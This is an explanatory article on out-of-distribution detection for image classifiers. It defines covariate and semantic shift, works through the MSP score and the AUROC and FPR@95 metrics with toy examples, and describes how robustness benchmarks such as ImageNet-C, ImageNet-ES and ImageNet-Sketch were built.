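# Covariate shift, semantic shift, and near and far out-of-distribution data: how they are defined and built into benchmarks

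## The classifier, the detector and the scores used to judge it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike a model's training data. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign pictures to a fixed list of classes. A picture can differ from the training data by showing a familiar class in an unfamiliar way (covariate shift) or by showing a class not on the list (semantic shift). Detection research focuses mostly on new classes, which its benchmarks divide into near and far.

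The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier that should reject selfies its users upload, and a driving system that should hand control back to the driver when it encounters an object that was not in its training data. Ordinary classifiers do neither, because their training rests on what the survey calls the closed-world assumption, which is that every picture the classifier is given will come from the same source as the training pictures. Data from that source are called in-distribution (ID).

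### A classifier with ten answers

CIFAR-10 is the usual small example. Alex Krizhevsky, who made the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes it as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. These classes are the label set of any classifier trained on the data. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, and "truck" includes only big trucks. Pickup trucks belong to neither class, so they are outside the label set, just as apples are.

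Now give such a classifier a picture of an apple. The network turns the pixels into ten numbers, f₁ to f₁₀, called logits, one for each class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀))

Each probability is positive and the ten add up to 1. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. It has no eleventh class for "none of these", so it labels the apple as a frog, a bird or whichever other class has the highest logit.

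The winning probability can be high even when the input belongs to none of the ten classes. It is always at least 10%, since the ten probabilities add up to 1, but it can be much higher because the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. If nine logits are equal and the tenth is 3 points higher, the winning probability is 69%, and if the tenth is 5 points higher, it is 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average winning probability of 91%.

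Softmax is only part of the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier needs only the features that separate its classes from one another, so training doesn't push it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. A cat-or-dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to have some feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, even though it looks like neither. In one test, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for the dogs were close to those for the cats, and a detector that measured distances between these features did barely better than guessing.

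A classifier can be given an extra class for "anything else", but that class may miss inputs that don't resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues tested this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

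### From a score to a decision

A detector works on top of the classifier. For each image x it computes a single number, the OOD score S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, write the rule this way:

- if S(x) ≥ λ, flag the image as OOD;
- if S(x) < λ, accept it as ID.

An accepted image keeps the classifier's label, while a flagged image gets no label and may have to be checked by a person. The direction of the score is arbitrary. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reverses the rule, so high scores indicate ID. Multiplying every score by −1 converts between the two versions.

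The simplest detector in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as their baseline. It takes the largest of the softmax outputs and flags the image if that number is low. Here are invented outputs for two images:

| Class | Photograph of a dog | Photograph of an apple |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| automobile | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| bird | 0.01 | 0.22 |
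| cat | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| deer | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| dog | **0.91** | 0.04 |
| frog | 0.01 | **0.41** |
| horse | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ship | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| truck | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Subtracting the maximum from 1 makes high scores mean OOD. The dog then scores 0.09 and the apple 0.59. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts the dog with the label "dog" and flags the apple. Without the detector, the apple would have been accepted with the label "frog".

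MSP works here because the invented network gives no label a high probability for the apple. Had it given "frog" 0.94, the apple would have passed as in-distribution. MSP can also make the reverse error, giving a high OOD score to an ordinary picture of a truck because the network splits its probability evenly between "truck" and "automobile", even though the truck belongs to the label set. Li and colleagues explain that MSP measures uncertainty about which known label is right, not about whether any of them is. They also concede that MSP remains highly competitive with more elaborate detectors, which is why they use it as a test case.

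### AUROC and FPR@95

Changing the threshold to miss fewer OOD images tends to cause more false alarms, so researchers prefer a measure that covers all thresholds. The standard one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD image has a higher OOD score than a random ID image. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

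Six invented MSP-based scores are enough to compute it by hand. The dog and the apple are the ones from the table above.

| ID image | OOD score | OOD image | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.09 | leopard | 0.35 |
| ship | 0.20 | apple | 0.59 |
| truck | 0.62 | skyscraper | 0.80 |

Three ID and three OOD images make nine pairs. The leopard outscores the dog and the ship but not the truck, which makes two wins. The apple also wins two. The skyscraper outscores all three. That is 7 wins in 9 pairs, an AUROC of about 78%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

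The name comes from a graph that gives the same answer. One group of images is labelled positive and the other negative. For each threshold, the graph plots the true positive rate, the share of positives that the detector classes as positive, against the false positive rate, the share of negatives that it classes as positive. Suppose the OOD images are the positives. As the threshold moves down from the top, the skyscraper comes first and lifts the curve to 1/3. The truck then moves it 1/3 to the right, and the apple and the leopard lift it to 1, where it stays. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 7/9.

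FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, which is one point on the ROC curve. Lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it depends on which group counts as positive, and that choice varies between papers.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) treats ID images as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of OOD images the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. *OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang and colleagues, treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it detects 95% of OOD images. The two definitions give different values on the six scores above. With only three positives, the detector must identify all three to reach 95%.

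| Positive class | What the threshold must do | Resulting errors | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | accept the dog, ship and truck | leopard and apple accepted | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| OOD | flag the leopard, apple and skyscraper | truck flagged | 1 of 3, or 33% |

The AUROC is 7/9 whichever class is treated as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the sign of every score leaves the order of positive and negative within each pair unchanged.

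Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent for their choice, but the precedent is only partial. The main description of the 2016 image tests treats ID as positive, and the precision-recall figures are reported with each group as positive in turn. The field has not settled on a convention since. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes ID as positive. This has a practical advantage, because an engineer can set the threshold using only ID data, which are the data an engineer has. FPR@95 values from two papers are comparable only if both papers count the same group as positive.

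A detector can also have a high AUROC but a poor FPR@95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 network, using small crops from a dataset of other objects as the OOD images. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 34.7% of OOD images. Their method, ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the pixels before scoring, cut that to 4.3%. Both results are from an easy test. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) and found that MSP and closely related methods accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the same 95% setting.

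Neither measure reflects how rare novel images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images show new classes, and a detector catches 95 of them while flagging 10% of the rest. It raises 1,085 flags, of which 990 are false. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, changes with the proportion of novel images, so Hendrycks and Gimpel reported precision-recall figures alongside AUROC.

In standard detection, the in-distribution (ID) group consists of ordinary test images from the training source. Full-spectrum detection adds covariate-shifted images of the known classes to that group.

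### The distribution behind the data

The word "distribution" in all these names refers to an idealised account of the process that produced the training data. For example, people took pictures, a search engine found some of them, and someone attached labels. This process produces some combinations of picture and label often, some seldom, and some never. In a collection of animal pictures, a cat photograph labelled "cat" is common, but a photograph of a car never appears, whatever its label.

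Write x for the image and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes which images occur and how often, whatever their labels. The factor p(y|x) describes how likely each label is for a given image. A clear photograph of a dog has nearly all its probability on "dog". If the photograph is blurred, the probability may be split between "dog" and "cat". The support of the distribution is the set of images that can occur, meaning those with p(x) above zero. It is larger than the training set, since it can include a photograph of a dog that nobody has taken yet.

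A softmax output estimates p(y|x) and carries no direct information about p(x), which is the formal objection to MSP. The problem is worse outside the support of p(x), where p(y|x) is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined, but the network still returns probabilities.

Li and colleagues use a toy case to show that even a perfect model of p(x) can be a poor OOD detector. In their example, ID data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD data follow an identical curve centred on 2. A correct model of the ID data gives the points −2 and 2 the same low probability, so it scores them equally, although −2 is almost certainly ID. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks the points better. Good detection depends on how likely a point is under the ID curve compared with the OOD curve, and nobody knows the OOD curve in advance.

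Authors also differ on how far apart two distributions must be. Li and colleagues count any different distribution as OOD. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines OOD inputs as everything outside the set of ID inputs, which is a condition on support. Zhang and colleagues set a similar condition on p(x, y), requiring that the regions that hold nearly all of the OOD data hold effectively none of the ID data. The two bell curves fail that condition because each gives some probability to every stretch of the line.

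### Four images for a cat-or-dog classifier

This example uses a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, trained only on photographs. Four images test it in different ways. The softmax outputs are again invented.

| Image | Class in the label set? | Could it occur among the training photographs? | Top softmax output | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | yes | yes | dog, 0.98 | 0.02 |
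| Pencil sketch of a dog | yes | no, the training data hold no drawings | dog, 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Photograph of a fox | no | no, though the fur, pose and background look familiar | dog, 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Close-up of striped cloth (a texture) | no | no, and it shows no animal | cat, 0.56 | 0.44 |

With two classes, the top output is at least 0.5, so the OOD score ranges from 0 to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, MSP accepts the dog photograph and flags the cloth. It also accepts the fox, which the classifier labelled as a dog, and flags the sketch, which the classifier labelled correctly.

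Most people would call the fox a miss. The pencil sketch of a dog is harder to judge. It lies outside the support, so it is OOD under the definition in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* and under a literal reading of Zhang and colleagues' formal definition. But Zhang and colleagues also hold that a blurry picture of a dog stays in-distribution because "dog" is still in the label set, and the same reasoning applies to the sketch.

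## How covariate shift and semantic shift are defined

Statisticians introduced the term "covariate shift" for a narrow situation before OOD detection existed. OOD researchers later extended it to cases such as the dog sketch, which the original definition is not enough to classify.

### The statistical definition

Covariates are the inputs a model predicts from, such as pixels for an image classifier. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) deals with a model that learns from inputs following one distribution and then predicts on inputs following another. The input distribution p(x) changes, so some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same.

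Suppose indoor photographs make up 20% of the training data for the cat-or-dog classifier but 80% of the pictures it meets in use. An indoor photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Shimodaira's remedy is to weight each training example by

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Indoor photographs then count four times (80/20) and outdoor ones a quarter (20/80).

Later authors used the term loosely. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected the definitions in use and found that some contradicted others. Several required p(y|x) to stay the same, while one, by Cieslak and Chawla, required it to change. Another paper gave two definitions that were not equivalent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues recommended "dataset shift", a term from the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, for any difference in p(x, y) between training and test data.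 They then defined three special cases, including label shift, which they call prior probability shift.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the cat-or-dog classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y\|x) | More of the photographs come from indoors |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x\|y) | A kennel uses the classifier, and nine in ten photographs show dogs |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x) | p(x) | Photographs showing both animals used to get the label "dog" and now get "cat" |

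Label shift differs from covariate shift because it changes p(y|x) as well as p(x). For example, when the training data are half cats and half dogs, a blurred photograph might have a 60% probability of showing a dog, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the kennel, where dogs outnumber cats nine to one, the odds for the same photograph are multiplied by 9, which raises the probability to 93%.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie each definition to the direction of cause and effect. They allow covariate shift only in problems where the input determines the label, as a customer's behaviour does in credit card fraud. In medical diagnosis the disease, which is the label, produces the symptoms, and there they speak of label shift instead. Photographs of animals fit both descriptions, because the dog causes the picture but the annotator reads the label off the picture. If the label comes first, replacing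 every photograph with a sketch while keeping the same proportion of cats and dogs meets their definition of concept shift for such problems, in which p(x|y) changes and p(y) stays the same. OOD papers that call the dog sketch covariate shift treat the label as following from the image.

### New classes enter the definition

None of the three cases describes a fox. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, made room for it by sorting unfamiliar images according to class. In "non-semantic shift", the images show the training classes in another form, such as cartoons or sketches. In "semantic shift", they show classes that the training set lacks. Yang and colleagues, in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the two label-preserving and label-altering, and write them as formulas:

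- covariate shift: p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x);
- semantic shift: Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅, meaning that the training labels and the test labels have no member in common.

The first line is the statisticians' definition of covariate shift, but the second, which defines semantic shift, is new. Label shift changes only the proportions of the classes, whereas under semantic shift every test class had probability zero in training.

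Other authors blur this difference. The survey by Yang and colleagues writes "semantic (label) shift" as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), a formula the kennel satisfies even though it has no new classes. The survey also says that OOD samples should share no labels with the training data, which rules out the kennel but not the fox. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) likewise places semantic shift in P(Y) and adds that such shifts generally lead to a new label space.

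The condition applies to a whole test set. A set of nine dog images and one fox image fails it, because "dog" appears in both sets of labels. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping known and novel classes in separate groups. In practice, the question is therefore whether each image's correct label is in the label set.

### Where the training data run out

To call a change covariate shift, one has to know that p(y|x) is the same in training and in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example where this can be checked. The inputs are single numbers, drawn from two bell curves centred on −2 and 2 in the training data and on −1 and 1 in the test data. The probability of each label given the input follows the same S-shaped curve in both. At 1, the training density is still about 37% of its peak, so the training data contain plenty of points near 1 whose labels can be compared with those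 of nearby test points.

The dog sketch allows no such comparison. The training data hold no drawings, so p(x) is zero there and p(y|x) has no value. Consider two rules for labelling pictures:

1. Label any picture of a dog "dog" and any picture of a cat "cat".
2. Do the same for photographs, but swap the two labels for drawings.

The rules agree on every photograph, so even unlimited training photographs could not show which rule produced the labels. If the first rule produced both the training and test labels, p(y|x) is unchanged, but if the second rule produced the training labels and the first produced the test labels, p(y|x) has changed. The training data are the same in both cases. Shimodaira's weights fail for a related reason. Because p_train(x) is zero for a sketch, the formula divides by zero, and there is no training sketch to receive a larger weight.

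The fox photograph is ambiguous in the same way. No training picture shows a fox, so the training pictures also fit a rule under which "dog" covers every dog-like animal. Under that rule, the fox is a known class with an unfamiliar appearance, and the shift is covariate. The ordinary meaning of "dog", which includes drawn dogs and excludes foxes, rules this out. The training density is zero for both images, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

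This argument is compatible with the definitions of the two shifts, although it does not come from the papers that define them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* places both covariate-shifted and novel-class inputs outside the region of training inputs, yet describes p(y|x) as unchanged for the covariate-shifted ones. *ImageNet-OOD* also uses the classical formula, and one of its covariate-shift datasets, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of sketches of the training classes.

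The labelling convention need not be arbitrary. If ten people were asked to label a clear pencil drawing of a dog, all ten would probably say "dog". But the annotators' judgement then establishes that the label still applies after the change, and the formula cannot resolve disagreements about what a label covers.

### OpenOOD v1.5's Definition 1

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues remark that earlier papers, including theoretical ones, never defined which data count as OOD. Their Definition 1 fills the gap. Let D_ID be the in-distribution and D_OOD another distribution, both over pairs of an image and a label. D_OOD is out-of-distribution relative to D_ID if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region of such pairs where:

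- D_OOD has more than δ of its probability;
- D_ID has less than ε of its probability, for every ε > 0.

A probability smaller than every positive number is zero. The definition therefore requires that, for any share of the OOD data below 100%, such as 99% or 99.9%, some region contains that share and has zero probability of containing ID data.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a car image and a dataset of animals. A car and its label have zero probability of appearing together in the animal data, so the car is OOD.

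The same reasoning applies to the pencil sketches. The region made up of every sketch of a dog paired with the label "dog" contains all of the sketch data. The training distribution contains only photographs, so this region has zero probability under it. Both conditions hold, so the sketches are OOD, although Zhang and colleagues class covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. This conflict is an inference from the wording of Definition 1, and Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it. The conflict is less obvious in their own example, a blurry dog, because people do take blurry photographs and a mildly blurred dog may well lie within the training distribution.

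A few stray training images can change whether sketches count as OOD under Definition 1. Suppose 1 in 10,000 training pictures is a sketch, of the same sorts as the sketches in the test set. The region of sketches then has a probability of 0.0001 under D_ID, which is not smaller than every ε, so the sketches are no longer OOD. If a few fox photographs slipped into the training data with the label "dog", however, the pair (fox photograph, "fox") would still have probability zero and would still be OOD. Because Definition 1 includes the label, it reliably marks novel classes as OOD, but it marks known classes with a new appearance as OOD only if that appearance never occurred in training.

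The paper's Definition 2, which sets the goal for a detector, inherits the difficulty. It asks for the smallest possible "open space risk":

R = (share of OOD data accepted) / (share of OOD data accepted + share of ID data accepted)

If dog sketches count as OOD, a detector that accepts every photograph and every sketch has a risk of 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. It would have to reject every sketch to bring the risk to zero. In full-spectrum detection, which the same paper also evaluates, the detector should accept the sketches.

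There are two ways to remove the conflict. One is to let D_ID include dogs in every medium, but then it is no longer the distribution the training data came from. The other is to apply Definition 1 to labels alone. D_OOD is then out-of-distribution if its labels have probability zero in training, which is the disjoint-labels condition again. Zhang and colleagues in effect do this when they move from the general definition to image classification, where they sort images by whether the true label belongs to the ID label set.

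The survey by Yang and colleagues defines OOD samples as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", so the user decides which shifts count as OOD. For most image classifiers that means new classes, but for a medical classifier whose owner wants no predictions on unfamiliar scans, it can also include a change in appearance.

### Splitting the input into two parts

Arora, Huang and He (2021) take another approach in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They assume that every input has semantic features φ_s, which bear on the label, and background features φ_b, which are independent of it. In a film review, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic if the task is to tell praise from criticism, while "movie" is background. Moving from film reviews to book reviews replaces "movie" with "book" but leaves the words of praise roughly the same. They call this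 background shift. An example of semantic shift is a flight-booking system receiving a request for meal vouchers.

Under their assumptions, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) ∝ p(φ_s|y) · p(φ_b|y) · p(y)

Background features are independent of the label, so the middle factor is the same for every label and drops out, leaving p(y|x) ∝ p(φ_s|y) · p(y). An ideal classifier's probabilities therefore do not depend on the background, and a detector built on them, such as MSP, should miss background shift.

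Arora, Huang and He tested this in 2021 by comparing MSP with a language model's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. They trained on one set of film reviews and used Yelp's business reviews as OOD data. MSP's AUROC was 57.5%, not far above chance, while perplexity's was 98.7%. The classifier was about as accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4%) as on the film reviews (93.8%). When the OOD data were news stories from new categories, MSP did better, with an AUROC of 78.9% against 60.2% for perplexity. Overall, perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background-shift pairs, and MSP did better on both semantic-shift pairs.

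*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports a similar contrast for BLOOD, a detector based on how a network encodes a text rather than on the network's outputs. BLOOD beat the other detectors on background shift, where some of them ranked inputs worse than chance, but did poorly on semantic shift.

The split between semantic and background features also addresses the gap identified in the off-support argument, by defining p(y|x) for inputs outside the training data. If the medium of a picture is a background feature, p(y|x) depends only on the animal, so it is defined for sketches as well as photographs. But a training set of only photographs cannot confirm that the medium is a background feature, because the medium never varies. The assumption formalizes the labelling convention but does not derive it from data, and which features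 count as semantic depends on the classes being distinguished.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, use a split that needs no labels. They pass each image through a low-pass filter, which works like a slight blur. The blurred image x_L contains the low frequencies: broad shapes and areas of colour. Subtracting it from the original leaves x_H, the high frequencies, which include sharp edges, fine texture and noise. They then define two shifts:

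- semantic shift: the distribution of x_L changes, while the distribution of x_H given x_L stays about the same;
- covariate shift: the distribution of x_H given x_L changes, while the distribution of x_L stays about the same.

This definition works well for sensor noise, which alters fine detail but not broad shapes. To catch such faults, Viviers and colleagues built a detector that models x_H given x_L. They limit the definition to shifts within one domain, such as different cameras or lighting, and treat the move from photographs to sketches as a separate kind of covariate shift.

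Even within those limits, the definition misclassifies some cases. Adding a constant c to every pixel brightens a photograph. Blurring leaves a constant unchanged, so the low-frequency part becomes x_L + c, and the high-frequency part, (x + c) − (x_L + c), is still x_H. Because only the low frequencies change, the brightening breaks the condition for covariate shift. Where fine detail depends little on overall brightness, it also meets the condition for semantic shift, so a brightly lit dog would count as new content. Yet Viviers and colleagues give varied lighting as an example of a minor covariate shift, and they say a good method should respond to changes in all frequency bands, including contrast. Raising the contrast multiplies both parts of the image, so in general it fits neither definition.

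The opposite error can occur with textures. If a classifier sorts fabrics by weave, a new fabric may have the same average colour as a known one and differ only in its threads. Only the high frequencies then differ, so the new class counts as a covariate shift under the definition. This error is possible because Viviers and colleagues separate the two kinds of shift by frequency, but the classes in a label set can differ at any frequency.

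### Different names for the same shifts

Much of the literature describes the same two shifts under other names, and some names mean different things in different papers. The most confusing is "concept shift", which Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) use when the same inputs acquire different labels. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, use it for novel classes. They start from the 2012 definition, which holds p(x) fixed, but note that images rarely change in meaning while p(x) stays the same. They therefore loosen the condition to p_train(x) ≈ p_test(x), meaning that superficial statistics of the images may carry over. Their example, with CIFAR-10 as training data, is CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs from classes the classifier has never seen, rather than CIFAR-10 pictures with new labels.

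Papers use the term "OOD" differently. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) use the terms "covariate-shifted OOD" and "semantic OOD", while *OpenOOD v1.5* calls the first group covariate-shifted ID. Readers who miss this difference could misread the results, because "OOD accuracy" in *The Best of Both Worlds* is the share of covariate-shifted images that the classifier labels correctly. It excludes novel-class images, which have no correct label for the classifier to choose. The meaning of "near-OOD" also varies, and the 2023 paper on BLOOD uses it for background shift as well as for new classes.

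| Term | Where it appears | Usual equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-semantic shift | Hsu and colleagues | Covariate shift |
| Background shift | Arora, Huang and He | Covariate shift |
| Sensory anomaly | Survey by Yang and colleagues | Covariate-shifted input, when the task is to flag it |
| Covariate-shifted OOD | *The Best of Both Worlds*, by Zhang and colleagues | Covariate-shifted ID (csID) |
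| Concept shift | Tian and colleagues | Semantic shift |
| Semantic (label) shift | Survey by Yang and colleagues | Semantic shift, not the statisticians' label shift |

### Two questions, four combinations

Class and appearance can change separately or together, so a single scale from in-distribution to out-of-distribution cannot describe every image. Hsu and colleagues combine the two kinds of change using DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes as photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture. They divide the classes into groups A and B and train only on photographs of group A. The model then has three kinds of unfamiliar data: sketches of A, photographs of B and sketches of B. They add that a model generally cannot tell semantic from non-semantic shift, and they use one variable for both, which records whether an input is in the training domain.

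Tian and colleagues use standard datasets for the same four cases. CIFAR-10 is the training data. CIFAR-10-C changes the appearance by adding noise, blur and other damage to CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-100 changes the classes, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, changes both. The table below lists these datasets beside the four images for the cat-or-dog classifier. The striped cloth counts as changed in appearance because a close-up of a texture has none of the fur, poses or backgrounds of the training photographs.

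| | Familiar appearance | Changed appearance |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | No shift: photograph of a dog; CIFAR-10 test images; DomainNet photographs of A | Covariate shift: pencil sketch of a dog; CIFAR-10-C; DomainNet sketches of A |
| **Novel class** | Semantic shift: photograph of a fox; CIFAR-100; DomainNet photographs of B | Both shifts: close-up of striped cloth; SVHN; DomainNet sketches of B |

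## How test sets with familiar classes and changed appearance are built

Researchers can build a covariate-shifted ID (csID) test set by altering labeled images, in which case each altered copy keeps its original's label. They can also collect new images, which people then have to label. Five test sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers cover both approaches.

| Dataset | Starting material | Change | Why the label should still hold |
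|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Labelled ImageNet photographs | Software adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage | Copied from the original |
| ImageNet-ES | Labelled ImageNet photographs | A camera photographs them again under different light and settings | Copied from the original |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Google Images results | Black-and-white sketches only | The makers removed wrong images by hand |
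| ImageNet-R | Mostly Flickr results | Paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions | Paid workers, then graduate students, filtered the images |
| ImageNet-V2 | Flickr photographs | None intended | Paid workers selected the images and the makers reviewed them |

### Damaging a labelled photograph

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The types include motion blur, fog, frost, pixelation and three kinds of noise. Each type has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions, for a total of 3.75 million.

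One of the types, impulse noise, replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones, as bit errors can. Hendrycks and Dietterich illustrate it with five pictures of the same frog. The table below uses invented percentages and a simplified version of the noise, in which each pixel is either unchanged or lost. A 3 × 3 patch is intact only if all nine of its pixels are, so when 10% of pixels are lost, a patch has a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of being intact.

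| Severity | Pixels lost | 3 × 3 patches intact | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% | frog |
| 2 | 10% | 39% | frog |
| 3 | 20% | 13% | frog |
| 4 | 30% | 4% | frog |
| 5 | 40% | 1% | frog |

By severity 4 almost no fine texture is left. Even at severity 5, 60% of the pixels keep their original values, so a large frog on a plain background may still be easy to see, though a small one among leaves may not be. The label is always "frog" because the procedure copies it from the clean photograph.

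The formula that Hendrycks and Dietterich give for corruption robustness contains the same assumption:

robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here f is the classifier, c(x) is the corrupted image and y is the label of the clean image x. The formula counts any answer other than y as an error, even if the image is too damaged for anyone to recognise. Hendrycks and Dietterich defend using the clean image's label by noting that many corruptions, such as snow, blur and pixelation, do not confuse people. They also describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", which leaves some doubt about whether people could recognise the most severely corrupted images.

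That doubt remains with their summary score, which adds up a network's errors over the five severities and divides the total by AlexNet's, an older network. In 2019, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's errors on this measure. If an image is unrecognizable, both networks will nearly always get it wrong, which pushes the ratio towards 100%, so we learn little about either network from it.

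Software can change the style of a labelled photograph. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses Stylized ImageNet as a test, which consists of validation photographs passed through artistic filters that destroy their texture.

### Photographing the image again

ImageNet-C contains pictures that were damaged after a camera recorded them. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built ImageNet-ES to cover changes that arise in the camera itself. They displayed 2,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, one at a time on a screen in a darkened room. They photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off, at different sensitivities (ISO), shutter speeds and lens openings. The dataset has 202,000 captures.

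Its test half contains 64,000 captures of 1,000 of the images. Each image is captured 32 times under each of two lighting conditions, 27 times with manual settings and five times with auto exposure. The manual settings combine three values each of ISO (250 to 16,000), shutter speed (1/1000 to 1/4 of a second) and aperture (f/16 to f/5). The brightest setting has roughly 160,000 times the exposure of the darkest (64 × 250 × 10.24). Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some captures lose essential visual features.

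Three people reviewed the captures of each image beside the original to check that the camera had recorded them consistently and that they were aligned. Because the reviewers could see the original, the review did not test whether people could identify the object from a capture alone.

A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps change its appearance less than they would change that of most real objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses objects that give off no light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these are printed images. The dataset has 192,000 captures across six lighting conditions. It leaves out the condition with both lamps off, in which a print would look black.

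The 2025 paper tested the same 12 models on both datasets. The table gives the percentage of images that each of three models labelled correctly, and the average for all 12. DINOv2-g, the largest of the 12, has 1.1 billion parameters.

| Model | Original images | ImageNet-ES, auto exposure | ImageNet-ES, average manual setting | Diverse, auto exposure | Diverse, average manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
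| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of 12 | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

Auto exposure is designed to produce pictures that look good to people, and ResNet-50 did worse on ImageNet-ES with it than with the average manual setting. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 labelled 79.0% of captures correctly at the best camera settings and 4.5% at the worst.

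The averages include both captures that are hard to classify and captures from which the class can't be recovered. When Baek and colleagues picked the best of the 27 manual captures for each scene after the fact, DINOv2-g's accuracy on ImageNet-ES Diverse rose from 35.3% to 92.8%. Nearly every scene therefore had at least one capture from which the class was recoverable. We can't tell from this result how many of the other captures had lost the class, and picking the best of 27 attempts also gives the model credit for some lucky guesses.

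### Collecting renditions of known classes

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain existing pictures that people drew, painted, sewed or carved. For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names and limited the results to black and white. They started with 100 results per class and deleted by hand any pictures that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 pictures remained in a class, they added flipped and rotated copies to bring it to 50. In 2019, AlexNet labelled 12% of the sketches correctly, compared with 56.5% of the original validation photographs.

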